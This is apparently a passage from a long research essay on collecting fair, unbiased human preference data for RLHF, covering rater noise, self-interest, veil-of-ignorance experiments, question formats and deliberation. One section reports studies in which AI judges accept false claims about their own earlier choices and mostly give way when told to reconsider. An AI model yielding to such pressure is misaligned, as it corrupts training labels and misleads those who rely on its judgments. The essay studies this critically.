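A bigger limitation is that random swaps do not imitate framing effects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) finds that even minimal changes to an interface can alter how people turn their judgments into choices. If a wording change moves many raters in the same direction, it biases the labels in that direction, and Wu's results for random swaps may understate the problem.

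### AI judges under pressure

Replacing raters with AI judges may not avoid these problems, because some models accept false claims about which reply they chose. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies each. After a model chose a reply and explained why, the next message calmly congratulated it on preferring the *other* reply and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

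The models could easily object because their earlier explanations were still in context. When Wu initially asked for a choice without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time.

Disagreement had a much stronger effect. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results for this condition gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

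All fifteen models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer judges. Nobody normally argues with an AI judge in a training pipeline, but the result matters more if the prompt reveals which answer someone wants. When Ana writes that the bank obviously cheated her, a judge that tends to give in may favour the reply that agrees with her. Wu's experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to check by giving the judge the same two replies with and without "obviously" in Ana's message.

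### Building the noise into the model

Flips cause trouble mainly when the developer ignores them. A developer who knows the flip rate can use the formula in reverse to calculate what the vote share would be without flips. If A gets 71% of the votes and the flip rate is 15%, A's share without flips is (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 80%.

More elaborate models let the flip rate vary. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley-Terry that estimates how reliable each worker is. Crowd-BT treats a worker's answers as a mixture of choices that follow the true scores and choices that follow the opposite of those scores. This is equivalent to the flip formula with a separate e for each worker. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate e for each pair, using features such as the length of the replies.

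Using the estimates can improve accuracy a great deal. With 40% simulated flips on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 70.8% with Xu and colleagues' method and 51.9% with standard Direct Preference Optimization. The method also did better in a model with 8 billion parameters (78.9% against 65.0%). This is strong evidence that a developer can correct flips that follow a learnable pattern. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because the simulated flips depended on measurable features of the replies, and the correction used some of the same features.

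Their method also assumes that each rater starts with a true preference, which an outside influence such as distraction then corrupts. A constructed preference does not fit this assumption, because the rater had no settled answer before being asked.

Estimating raters' reliability from their agreement has a further problem when most of them gain from the same reply. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true preference for each comparison together with each rater's reliability, and uses these estimates to weight the labels. It describes the true preference as a statistical summary, not as the one correct answer. But in the platform example, where 70% of raters gain from reply A, such a method could easily mistake the buyers for unreliable raters and strengthen the majority's bias.

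Modelling the bias is more promising. Ferrara and colleagues give each rater a parameter for how much that rater favours a chosen attribute, such as greater reply length, and estimate it during training. In the experiment with signatures, this removed 81% to 95% of the shift that standard training caused. With 227 real raters, it removed about half of the increase in length.

They also prove a limit that applies directly to fairness judgments. If enough raters judged the same comparisons, we can estimate from the votes how biased raters are *relative to each other*, but not how biased they are on average. This is because raising every rater's bias and lowering the attribute's true value by the same amount doesn't change the probability of any vote.

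Recall the 15% rent rise, which 75% of tenants and 40% of landlords called unfair by choosing reply A. The two groups' log-odds differ by 1.5, and the votes fit several explanations equally well:

| Explanation | Impartial share for A |
|---|---|
| Only the tenants are biased | 40% |
| Only the landlords are biased | 75% |
| Both are equally biased, in opposite directions | 59% |

Collecting more votes from tenants and landlords will not settle which row is right. In the signature case, a developer can reasonably decide that a name should not affect the score. But in the rent case, the raters were asked to judge the reply's verdict on whether the rise is unfair, so setting the effect of that verdict to zero would remove the answer along with the bias.

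An imperfect noise model may still be better than none. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that small errors in the assumptions about human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but only in specially constructed cases. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumptions. Knowing where the bias occurs also helps. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) analyses feedback that is biased only in some contexts, and shows that if those contexts are flagged, a learner can resolve the uncertainty by focusing a limited number of questions on them. A record of which prompts touch on a rater's interests could serve as a rough flag.

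Correcting one bias can bring out another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long replies during training, the model's replies became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers prove that scores on a fixed set of test replies cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that has replaced the bias with another. A team that corrects its reward model for siding with tenants should therefore have the newly trained model answer questions about rent, and check the answers for new faults as well as the old one.

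## Hide or balance the rater's own interest

A developer cannot tell from tenants' and landlords' votes which group is biased, so it has good reason to keep self-interest out of the judgments from the start. It can have people choose a rule before they know how the rule will affect them. It can also recruit raters who have nothing to gain, recruit equally from both sides, or ask each rater to judge from both perspectives.

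### Rawls, Harsanyi and the veil

The philosopher John Rawls described people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, they know nothing about their own status, race, gender, wealth or abilities, so they can't favour themselves. Rawls wanted to find principles that free and equal people could all accept as fair. He argued that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow economic inequality only if opportunities were fair and the inequality benefited the worst-off the most.

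The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and reached a different conclusion. Suppose a flat rule gives four people 4, 5, 6 and 7 units of welfare, while a steep rule gives them 1, 5, 9 and 13. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four can expect 5.5 units under the flat rule and 7 under the steep one. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the higher average, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls would prefer the flat rule because its worst-off person gets 4 units instead of 1.

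Harsanyi's chooser knows the odds of ending up in each position, and Rawls's does not. Philosophers still argue over whether assuming equal odds is legitimate, and Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* rejects one recent version of the assumption. Schokkaert and Tarroux's *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (2021) reports that almost all the laboratory experiments it reviews give participants the odds, so these experiments are closer to Harsanyi's device than to Rawls's.

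### A harvesting game with an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the veil to rules for an AI system. In five online studies, 2,508 people in the UK played a game in which they harvested trees for a bonus. Each played in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to some players' harvests. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in denser fields. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards. The other three players in each group were programs, but only participants in the fourth study knew this.

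| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, veil against no veil (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3. Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4. Other players described as bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5. Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a share from 50% without the veil to 72% behind it. The two large studies give the best estimates of the size of the effect, and these are much lower than the first study's.

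The article reports that most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, but gives the comparison in odds ratios instead of shares. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, published a chart whose description gives a likelihood of almost 75% behind the veil and almost 25% without it. Maximising the total would then account for about 25% and 75%. These numbers fit the odds ratio in the first study, but the figure for people who knew their field is puzzling. About half of them had one of the two poorer fields, so if everyone had followed their own interest, about half would have chosen to help the worst-off. The 25% may therefore be an estimate for a particular field and not a simple share. (The description also says that this bar is about half the height of the other, which doesn't fit 25%.)

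Gabriel and McKee write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the effect was not significant in the fifth study. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people engage less in moral reasoning when nobody describes the rules in words. But people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in the fifth study too. That study was also small, and the fourth, which was about the same size, only just reached significance (p = 0.049). If the labels did make the difference, part of the effect in the other studies may come from the sympathetic word "disadvantaged".

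After the game, participants learned that they would have a randomly chosen field in another, hypothetical round, and chose a rule again. The researchers focused on people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so. In the second study, this is how many kept their choice:

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
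| Maximise the total | 29% | 33% |

The researchers conclude that the veil leads people to make choices they still endorse when those choices no longer benefit them. That holds only for people who chose the rule of helping the worst-off, and there is a simpler explanation. Participants who knew they had a poor field could choose that rule purely for the bonus, then drop it when they got a rich field. People behind the veil could not have chosen it for that reason. The veil may therefore have changed *who* chose the rule without making anyone more committed to it. Participants also gave up nothing by keeping the rule in a hypothetical round.

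Risk aversion could instead explain the main effect, since someone who fears getting the worst field might want help to go there. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, two measures of political orientation explained 2.5% and 1.0%, and whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice explained 51.2%. This is good evidence that politics mattered little, but the comparison with risk is biased towards fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will easily describe that as fair. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) provides better evidence. It compared people's choices about distributing wealth with choices that involved the same risk to themselves but affected nobody else, and found that their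 social preferences were independent of their risk preferences.

### Other experiments with the veil

Czarnik's *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* reports a 2005 experiment in which people's judgments behind a veil of ignorance conflicted with what they did later. Students in Poland were about to decode one, two or four sheets of text for money. Before they knew how many sheets they would get, they divided 105 złoty among three imaginary people who had decoded one, two and four sheets. Of the 72 students who completed the experiment, 42 (58%) chose 15, 30 and 60 złoty, exactly proportional to the work.

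The students then learned their own workload, earned 15 złoty per sheet, and played in pairs with unequal earnings. Both players voted for a tax that took money from the higher earner and lost some of it in the transfer. In 29 of the first games, the lower earner could have followed their own earlier standard without giving up any of what they had called their fair share. In 23 of those 29, they took so much that they left the higher earner with less than that standard allowed. People can take money while believing that they shouldn't, so this doesn't prove that the lower earners had changed their minds about fairness. But it suggests that the hypothetical second choice in the harvesting game is weak evidence of what people would do if the choice cost them money.

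Experiments published since 2023 support the claim that the veil reduces selfishness, but show less clearly what people choose instead. None of those discussed here repeats the harvesting game. *When merit breeds luck (or not)* (Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian, 2023) had 180 participants in Italy vote on redistributing income that depended on a quiz and on luck. Those who did not know whether they had beaten their opponent in the quiz voted less selfishly. *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024) found that drawing attention to uncertainty about roles made people behave less selfishly, although describing the situation as a market made them more selfish.

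In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023), some participants said what was morally right before they knew whether they would decide how to divide money or only receive it. Those who then became deciders were willing to give up 92% more for their ideals than deciders who had not been asked, but their choices were also 33% more polarised. In their moral answers, 47% favoured the larger total, 18% the worse-off person, 18% equality and 14% their own gain. The comparison does not separate the effect of not knowing one's role from the effect of thinking about morality at all. Still, raters who set their own interests aside may disagree more, because they hold different principles.

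The harvesting game also offered only two rules. People given more options have often preferred a compromise. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a 1987 experiment by Frohlich and colleagues in which 25 of 27 groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reran an experiment of this kind with AI agents in place of students. The agents' judgments could differ from people's and depended on the model and the language, so the agents are not a substitute for human raters behind a veil.

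### Hiding the position

A real veil requires somebody to assign positions after the choice. An online platform could do this by asking people to choose a rule for disputed work before telling them whether they would be doing the work or checking it. But a tenant who rates a reply about rent already knows that she rents, and nobody can hide a rater's age or sex from them. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, point out that this problem affects laboratory experiments too, since participants always know who they really are.

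Removing details from the case is a partial solution, but it can hide relevant facts. If the tenant and landlord become "person X" and "person Y", raters may not realise that X could lose her home.

Raters could instead imagine not knowing their position, but their answer may then depend on the odds they imagine. Suppose a rent rule saves each of nine tenants £120 a year and costs their landlord £900. With an equal chance of being a tenant or the landlord, a rater who considers only expected money would lose £390 on average and reject the rule. With an equal chance of being any of the ten people, the same rater would gain £18 on average and accept it. The instructions therefore have to state the odds, and the choice of odds favours one side.

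A veil of ignorance can also fail to hide a rater's interest if she can guess her position. The participants in Italy, for example, had just taken the quiz and could guess how well they had done. Baumann and Liu (2026), in *Overconfidence behind the veil of ignorance*, have registered an experiment in which people form beliefs about their chance of reaching the top before they decide how to allocate income. A rater who expects to end up on top might favour a steeply unequal rule for selfish reasons.

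For feedback data, the veil seems most useful when people write general principles, such as those an AI judge applies, because they can choose a principle before knowing which cases it will decide. It is harder to use when a rater judging Ana's loan already identifies with Ana or the bank.

### Raters with no stake

Raters with no stake in the outcome don't need a veil of ignorance. Aguiar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a study of 192 students in Germany. In each of 12 rounds, three people received unequal amounts of money according to arbitrary positions, and participants divided a further sum among them. Some participants were among the three but did not know their position. Others received a fixed payment, so their choice could not affect their own earnings. Half of these outsiders were still given a low, medium or high position, like the people they were judging.

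| Who decided | Choices that left all three people with equal totals |
|---|---|
| One of the three, position hidden | 57% |
| Outsider with a known position | 54% |
| Outsider with no position | 68% |

Because the initial inequality was arbitrary, the researchers regard equal totals as the impartial result. By that standard, outsiders with no position were the most impartial. Outsiders who had a position tended to favour people in the same one, although they gained nothing from it. When outsiders with a low position departed from equal totals, they left low-position people with about 20 more of the 180 units than outsiders with no position did. A paid rater who has no loan but was once refused one could lean towards Ana in the same way. Bernasconi and colleagues found a similar pattern in one situation, where luck had put the better quiz player behind. Outsiders who had more often been the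 better player in other rounds voted for more redistribution.

The researchers also report that attitudes to risk affected only the people behind the veil, but the data don't show that the effect was limited to them. The estimated effects were similar in all three roles (0.17, 0.14 and 0.11), and the estimates for outsiders were much less precise because there were far fewer outsiders.

Raters with no stake are still subject to framing effects. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, asked 206 outsiders on Mechanical Turk how much of a lottery winner's money to give to the loser. The possible results were the same in both versions of the question, but 12.3% gave nothing when they only had to type an amount, compared with 38.0% when they first had to say whether they wanted to redistribute at all.

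A team that uses uninvolved raters has to pay for screening, and for some questions it may find nobody suitable. It could ask retired people about rejected crowdwork, but almost everyone has a personal stake in tax questions. Uninvolved raters' answers are also not interchangeable with answers given behind a veil of ignorance. Schokkaert and Tarroux repeatedly found that the two methods lead to different judgments, and the direction of the difference varies between studies.

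### Recruiting both sides or asking for both views

Recruiting equal numbers from each side lets raters use what they know but, as in the platform example, cancels self-interest only if it is equally strong on both sides. It can also be expensive. If one rater in 20 is a landlord, a team has to screen about 1,000 people to find 50 landlords. Counting each landlord's vote more heavily is cheaper but much less precise. With 95 tenants and 5 landlords, giving each side half the total weight makes the result about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted raters.

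The team also has to decide which groups count as sides. A rent rise affects tenants and landlords, but a cap on rents may also affect people who are still looking for a flat. Equal numbers from each side are not always fair, for example if a panel on burglary had as many burglars as victims.

Asking each rater to judge from both sides avoids this search. A tenant could choose between the two replies about the 15% rent rise first as herself and then as the flat's owner. Suppose 75% of tenants call the rise unfair as themselves and 55% do so as imagined owners. The 20-point gap shows that the role affects their judgments. But if only 40% of real landlords call the rise unfair, imagining the role has not reproduced the landlords' view. The remaining 15 points could come from landlords' stronger self-interest, knowledge that tenants lack, or other differences between the groups.

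This design doubles the number of answers, and raters may keep their second answer close to the first to seem consistent. If the team randomises which side comes first, it can check for this by comparing only the first answers. The experiments described here offer little direct evidence on the method. In two of the sessions in Germany, people decided both from behind the veil and as outsiders, which made no significant difference to their choices, but they never argued for two opposing sides. Judging from both sides is also likely to fail when raters know the other side only as a stereotype.

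### What affected people know

Raters who have an interest in a case often know the most about it, which is a serious objection to excluding them. Ana may know that the bank never asked why she missed her payments, and a crowdworker may know that a platform rejects good work without reading it. If 75% of tenants and 50% of outsiders call a rent rise unfair, the outsiders may be more impartial, or they may not know what it costs to move. In the second case, replacing tenants with outsiders would remove evidence along with bias.

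One reply is to collect testimony and verdicts separately. The team asks people on both sides what happens in such cases and how it affects them, but not who is right. It checks what it can, because interested people may mention only facts that help them. It then randomly splits 400 uninvolved raters into two equal groups and shows the checked testimony to only one. If 65% of the raters who saw the testimony call the rent increase unfair, compared with 50% of those who didn't, the testimony has changed the verdict even though no tenants were among the raters.

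James Konow's experiment in *The Moral High Ground* provides some support for this approach. It varied both people's role and the information they received. According to Aguiar and colleagues, Konow concluded that relevant information reduces bias among people with a stake and brings outsiders closer to agreement. If so, the testimony may be worth showing to tenants and landlords as well.

The 10-point gap that remains between the informed outsiders and the tenants may come from self-interest, or from something that is hard to convey in writing, such as living for months with the fear of having to move. A summary can also leave out details that its writers thought unimportant.

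Separating testimony from verdicts also doesn't answer the objection that affected people should share in the decision itself, not just supply evidence. Weidinger and Gabriel accept much of this objection in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023). They say that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles and that experiments like theirs cannot replace democratic procedures. A team can respect both this objection and the concern about raters' self-interest by recording the verdicts of tenants, landlords and uninvolved raters separately. Whoever uses the data can then see which group's judgment the model has learned.

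## Choose the question format, the information and the time to reflect

Suppose 60% of uninvolved raters call the refusal of Ana's loan fair, and 75% do after the team adds an example and gives them more time. The new design changed the answers, but the higher figure doesn't show that it improved them. A better design would make raters more likely to give the same answer next week, or less likely to change it when the question says "rejected" instead of "turned down". Researchers who compare elicitation designs have rarely measured either effect.

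### Scores or paired choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two most common answer formats. Raters scored individual language model replies from 1 to 7, and raters also compared the same replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so that a reply scored 5 beat one scored 4. Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

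| | Choice: equal | Choice: reply 1 | Choice: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Reply 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Reply 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of the mismatches (45% of all pairs), the two replies tied in one format but not the other. This can happen when a rater slightly prefers one of two good replies but still gives both a 6. In 14.2% of pairs, the reply that won in one format lost in the other.

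It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the format. The researchers' examples suggest that different people did the two tasks, and people disagree even when they use the same format. In the paired-choice task, a rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between the formats. Disagreement between the formats was therefore about as common as disagreement between raters within the paired-choice task.

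Older evidence shows that format can affect a single person's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 finding that people may choose A over B but assign B a higher numerical value.

The format also affects how good a trained model looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on paired choices, both collected from the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 replies. When people judged the results in pairs, selecting with the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 points for the score-trained one. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. A team that trains and tests with paired choices could therefore overestimate its progress.

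Later work mostly favours paired choices, at least for agreement between raters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that art experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. The advantage tended to be larger for vaguer criteria. In a test with eight people, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing captions was faster than scoring them and led to more agreement.

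But raters can also agree because they all react to something irrelevant. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tested AI judges, comparing replies side by side amplifies small differences in tone or style. Side-by-side comparison can also produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

"Fair" is a vague criterion, so paired choices may help raters agree on it. But they can't show that a rater considers both options unfair, because someone who objects to both of the bank's cut-off rules still has to pick one. A team that wants to know whether a rule is acceptable has to ask about that rule separately.

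### Let raters say they are undecided

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 30% of its answers. The next table shows how the result depends on what a researcher does with the coin-flip answers.

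| Treatment of undecided answers | Votes for the more popular patient | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could be undecided | 83% | 1.62 |
| Drop the coin flips | 89% | 2.06 |
| Count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% | 1.22 |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduces the result of forcing everyone to choose. Matching that result would require about 71% of the coin flips to become votes for the more popular patient. Undecided people therefore seem to lean the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

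Forcing a choice can also make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. If 95% of forced choices favour one patient, a reward model learns to score that patient 2.9 points higher, even though most people would leave the choice to chance.

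Developers often drop undecided answers. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" choices before training because their training formula could not learn from them. Dropping these answers corresponds to the second row of the table, which gives the largest lead. It is safer to report the undecided share separately and check whether the trained model changes when undecided answers count as half-votes.

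Raters can also be undecided for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared how well several explanations fit each person's answers. The best fit for some people was that they flipped a coin when the patients seemed nearly equal, and for others that they did so when both patients had strong claims. A team should therefore ask undecided raters why they can't choose.

Alternatively, a team can keep every vote and ask raters how confident they are. Confidence differs from strength of preference, since a rater can be certain that one reply is only slightly fairer. Before giving confident answers more weight, the team should repeat some questions to check that raters change those answers less often. The confidence score is useful if raters change 25% of their "unsure" answers and 5% of their "sure" ones, but it adds almost nothing if they change 16% and 14%.

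Reading behaviour may also reveal indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among raters who switched back and forth between two replies at least twice, and more agreement among those who reread. This doesn't show that rereading improves judgments, since hard pairs could cause both the switching and the disagreement. But the findings give a team no reason to prevent rereading with a short time limit.

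### Spell out who gains and who loses

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tested whether people choose different group fairness measures after considering who benefits from a decision. At a laboratory in Zurich, 109 science and engineering students read about an employment agency that uses a model to decide which job seekers get coaching. In the story, nobody finds work without coaching, coaching costs $10,000 per person, and someone who finds a job earns $150,000 instead of receiving $75,000 in benefits. The students saw how often the model was right and wrong about white and Black job seekers, and rated the fairness of its decisions from 1 to 7.

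Next, 54 students picked the most appropriate of four measures from a list. The other 55 answered two questions, and their answers determined which of the same four measures they chose. The first question was who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only coached people who find a job, or everyone the model is right about. The second was whether to compare the average benefit among all job seekers or only among those who would find work with coaching.

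| What to compare between the groups | White | Black | Chose it from the list | Chose it with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are right | 77% | 72% | 19 | 6 |
| Share who get coaching | 88% | 67% | 14 | 8 |
| Share of those whom coaching would help who get it | 95% | 87% | 17 | 31 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 69% | 46% | 4 | 10 |

(For the third measure, equality of opportunity, the paper gives 78% and 69%, but these figures match the share of coached people who found work. The table shows what the other rows imply, and the gap is similar.)

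The guided students clearly made different choices. The researchers emphasise the rise from 4 to 10 in the last row and report a z-score of 3.28, but the z-score for these counts is only about 1.7, too low to be significant at the usual 5% level. The larger change, towards equality of opportunity, may be due to the menu, because three of the six possible combinations of answers led to that measure. Students who clicked at random would have got it half the time, and the researchers could not distinguish the guided choices from random ones.

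Each student then calculated the gap between the groups on their chosen measure and rated the decisions again. These ratings did not differ clearly between the guided and unguided students. But students who had chosen the first measure, which had a 5-point gap, gave an average rating of 4.2, while those who had chosen the last, which had a 23-point gap, gave 2.5. Guidance could therefore change fairness ratings indirectly, by changing which gap people look at. Based on the averages for each measure, the guided students' ratings should be only about 0.2 points lower, a difference too small to detect with 109 people.

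The guidance contained no new facts about the consequences, and both groups had answered questions that tested their understanding of those consequences. The guidance changed what the students considered, so its effect is closer to framing than to learning.

### Train raters to apply a standard

A team can also teach raters what a question means. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, reports experiments in which people compared short routes in a driving game. Routes can be compared by the number of points the driver collects along the way or by how close the driver's decisions come to the best possible ones. These standards can conflict, because a driver can pick up coins while making poor progress towards the goal. Similarly, a rater can judge a loan decision by its result or by how the bank reached it.

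When the researchers displayed figures for each route, people's choices moved towards whichever standard the figures measured. Teaching people to apply a standard had the same effect, in a test with ten people per condition. But when people learned a standard in one game and then judged routes in another, only those who had learned to count points kept using their standard. The researchers suspect that the other, harder standard tired people out, and those who had learned it reported more trouble staying focused.

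Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards counting points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a game with random elements, a third question moved choices significantly towards a standard the researchers did not intend.

Better compliance did not always produce a better model. People trained to count points followed that standard closely, but reward models trained on their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers could detect this because they had set the true value of everything in the game, whereas a fairness dataset has no known true values to check against.

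The experiments still suggest that a team could train fairness raters by explaining the difference between a fair procedure and a fair result, letting them practise on loan decisions, and testing them on hiring decisions after a break. The team should also decide what to tell raters about the purpose of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted.

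### Written reasons and discussion

In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) found that asking people for reasons before they rated made their ratings less consistent. Students rated the same items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. Some had to think of reasons before each rating, and others had to follow their first impression. The table shows how far the average rating moved on a 50-point scale.

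| Items | Students | Reasons first | First impression | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 | – |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 | – |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers think that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easiest to put into words and weigh it differently each time. In two further experiments, the size of the effect depended on how complex the information was. This matters for fairness because cases like Ana's involve several considerations.

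The evidence is weak, though. The samples were small, and the first two results only just reached the 5% significance threshold. Participants also "deliberated" for only 4.6 seconds per Chinese character, compared with 2.4 seconds for a first impression. Unlike liking a jelly bean, judging fairness calls for reasons, so someone who can't say why Ana's refusal was unfair may have overlooked something.

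In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and harder questions. They asked 1,173 people in the US to rate their agreement with a policy, such as a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For the next seven minutes, one group talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and how an opponent might think. Another group answered similar questions in writing without help, and a third watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again and discussed it in groups of three.

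| Before the discussion | Changed their rating | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% |
| Writing | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Video | 17.4% | 6.4% |

The video row shows how often people change an answer within minutes without any prompting. People who were prompted to reflect changed more answers, which lowers repeat stability but may also mean that they reconsidered. By the end of the discussion, ratings in all three groups had moved by similar amounts, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a 7-point scale. The chatbot users had made more of their changes before the discussion and moved less during it than the video group. Their second ratings may therefore have been closer to their final views, but nobody asked them again on a later day. People who wrote without help ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video.

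Written reasons can still help a team interpret its data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyzed the PRISM data and found that raters' stated reasons matched the qualities they perceived in a reply. But information about individual raters improved predictions of their choices only slightly on average.

Discussion can also expose differences in what people mean by "fair". Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, developed a four-step procedure and tried it with 18 people without AI training, in the role of people subject to a credit-rating model:

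1. Explain: each person explores eight fairness measures in an interactive tool that shows how they apply to individual cases.
2. Ask: each person ranks their three preferred measures, gives reasons, and says how large a gap is acceptable.
3. Review: the members of a team go through the definitions together.
4. Negotiate: the team compares its members' preferences and agrees on one measure.

The question about gaps is easy to forget. Under the bank's single cut-off, Green's approval rate is 72% of Blue's. The bank would fail the 80% threshold from US law that Luo and colleagues mention, but a rater with a threshold of 70% would accept the same figures.

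The procedure records each person's view before the team meets, and feedback teams should do the same. After a negotiation, three people who agree no longer provide three independent judgments. One may have persuaded the others with a good argument, or the others may have given in to finish the session. Asking each person again in private a few days later would help to distinguish persuasion from giving in.

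### Stability, wording and averages

The next table separates effects on stability from effects on the average answer.

| Design | Stability when asked again | Average answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choices instead of scores | Not measured | Some pairs had a different winner |
| Option to flip a coin | Not measured | The lead depended on how researchers counted coin flips |
| Questions about who benefits | Not measured | People chose different measures but gave similar fairness ratings |
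| Training in a standard | Not measured | Choices usually moved towards the standard |
| Reasons before rating | Lower | Ratings of good and bad paintings stayed similar |
| Reflection with a chatbot | Lower within the session | Ratings moved in the same direction as without it |

None of these experiments tested whether the design made people less sensitive to irrelevant wording. That would require comparing the gap in answers between two equivalent wordings, with and without the new design. Detecting that a new design halves an 8-point framing effect would take about 4,700 raters in each of four groups, compared with about 600 per version to detect the effect itself. Showing both wordings to the same raters in separate sessions should take fewer, because differences between people largely cancel out.

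### Whether guidance teaches the designer's view

Guidance can produce agreement by telling people what to think. If a team teaches raters that refusing a loan is always unfair, the raters will agree with each other, give the same answer next week and ignore changes in wording, but their answers will reflect only the team's rule.

Kandul and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen without anyone dictating an answer. The students were free to choose, but half the routes through the questions led to a single measure. The researchers warn that a framework that "funnels" people towards certain measures will indirectly affect their fairness judgments. The training experiments with the driving game went further, since their stated aim was to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumptions.

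But guidance does not always push raters toward one verdict. In Li, Qian and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot instructed to stay neutral led more people to change their ratings but did not change the direction in which opinions moved. Explaining the difference between a fair procedure and a fair result also leaves raters free to reach either verdict.

A team can test its guidance by having two people who disagree about a case each write a version. One version might begin with why missed payments matter to a lender, and the other with how being refused a loan harms the applicant. Suppose the team randomly assigns 200 raters to each version. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second call the refusal fair, the raters are largely repeating what they read. If the figures are 56% and 54%, the guidance probably isn't determining their verdicts. A third group without guidance would show whether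 both versions shift verdicts in the same direction.

If a company wants raters to apply its own policy, it can legitimately train them to do so. But it should describe the resulting labels as applications of that policy, not as evidence of what ordinary people consider fair.

### Rewriting one question

The baseline question about Ana's refused loan gave the analyst's approval rate and her two missed payments, then asked which of two replies was "better", one calling the decision fair and the other unfair. A team could improve it in seven steps:

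1. Ask about the decision before showing any replies. "Better" invites raters to judge tone and length along with fairness.
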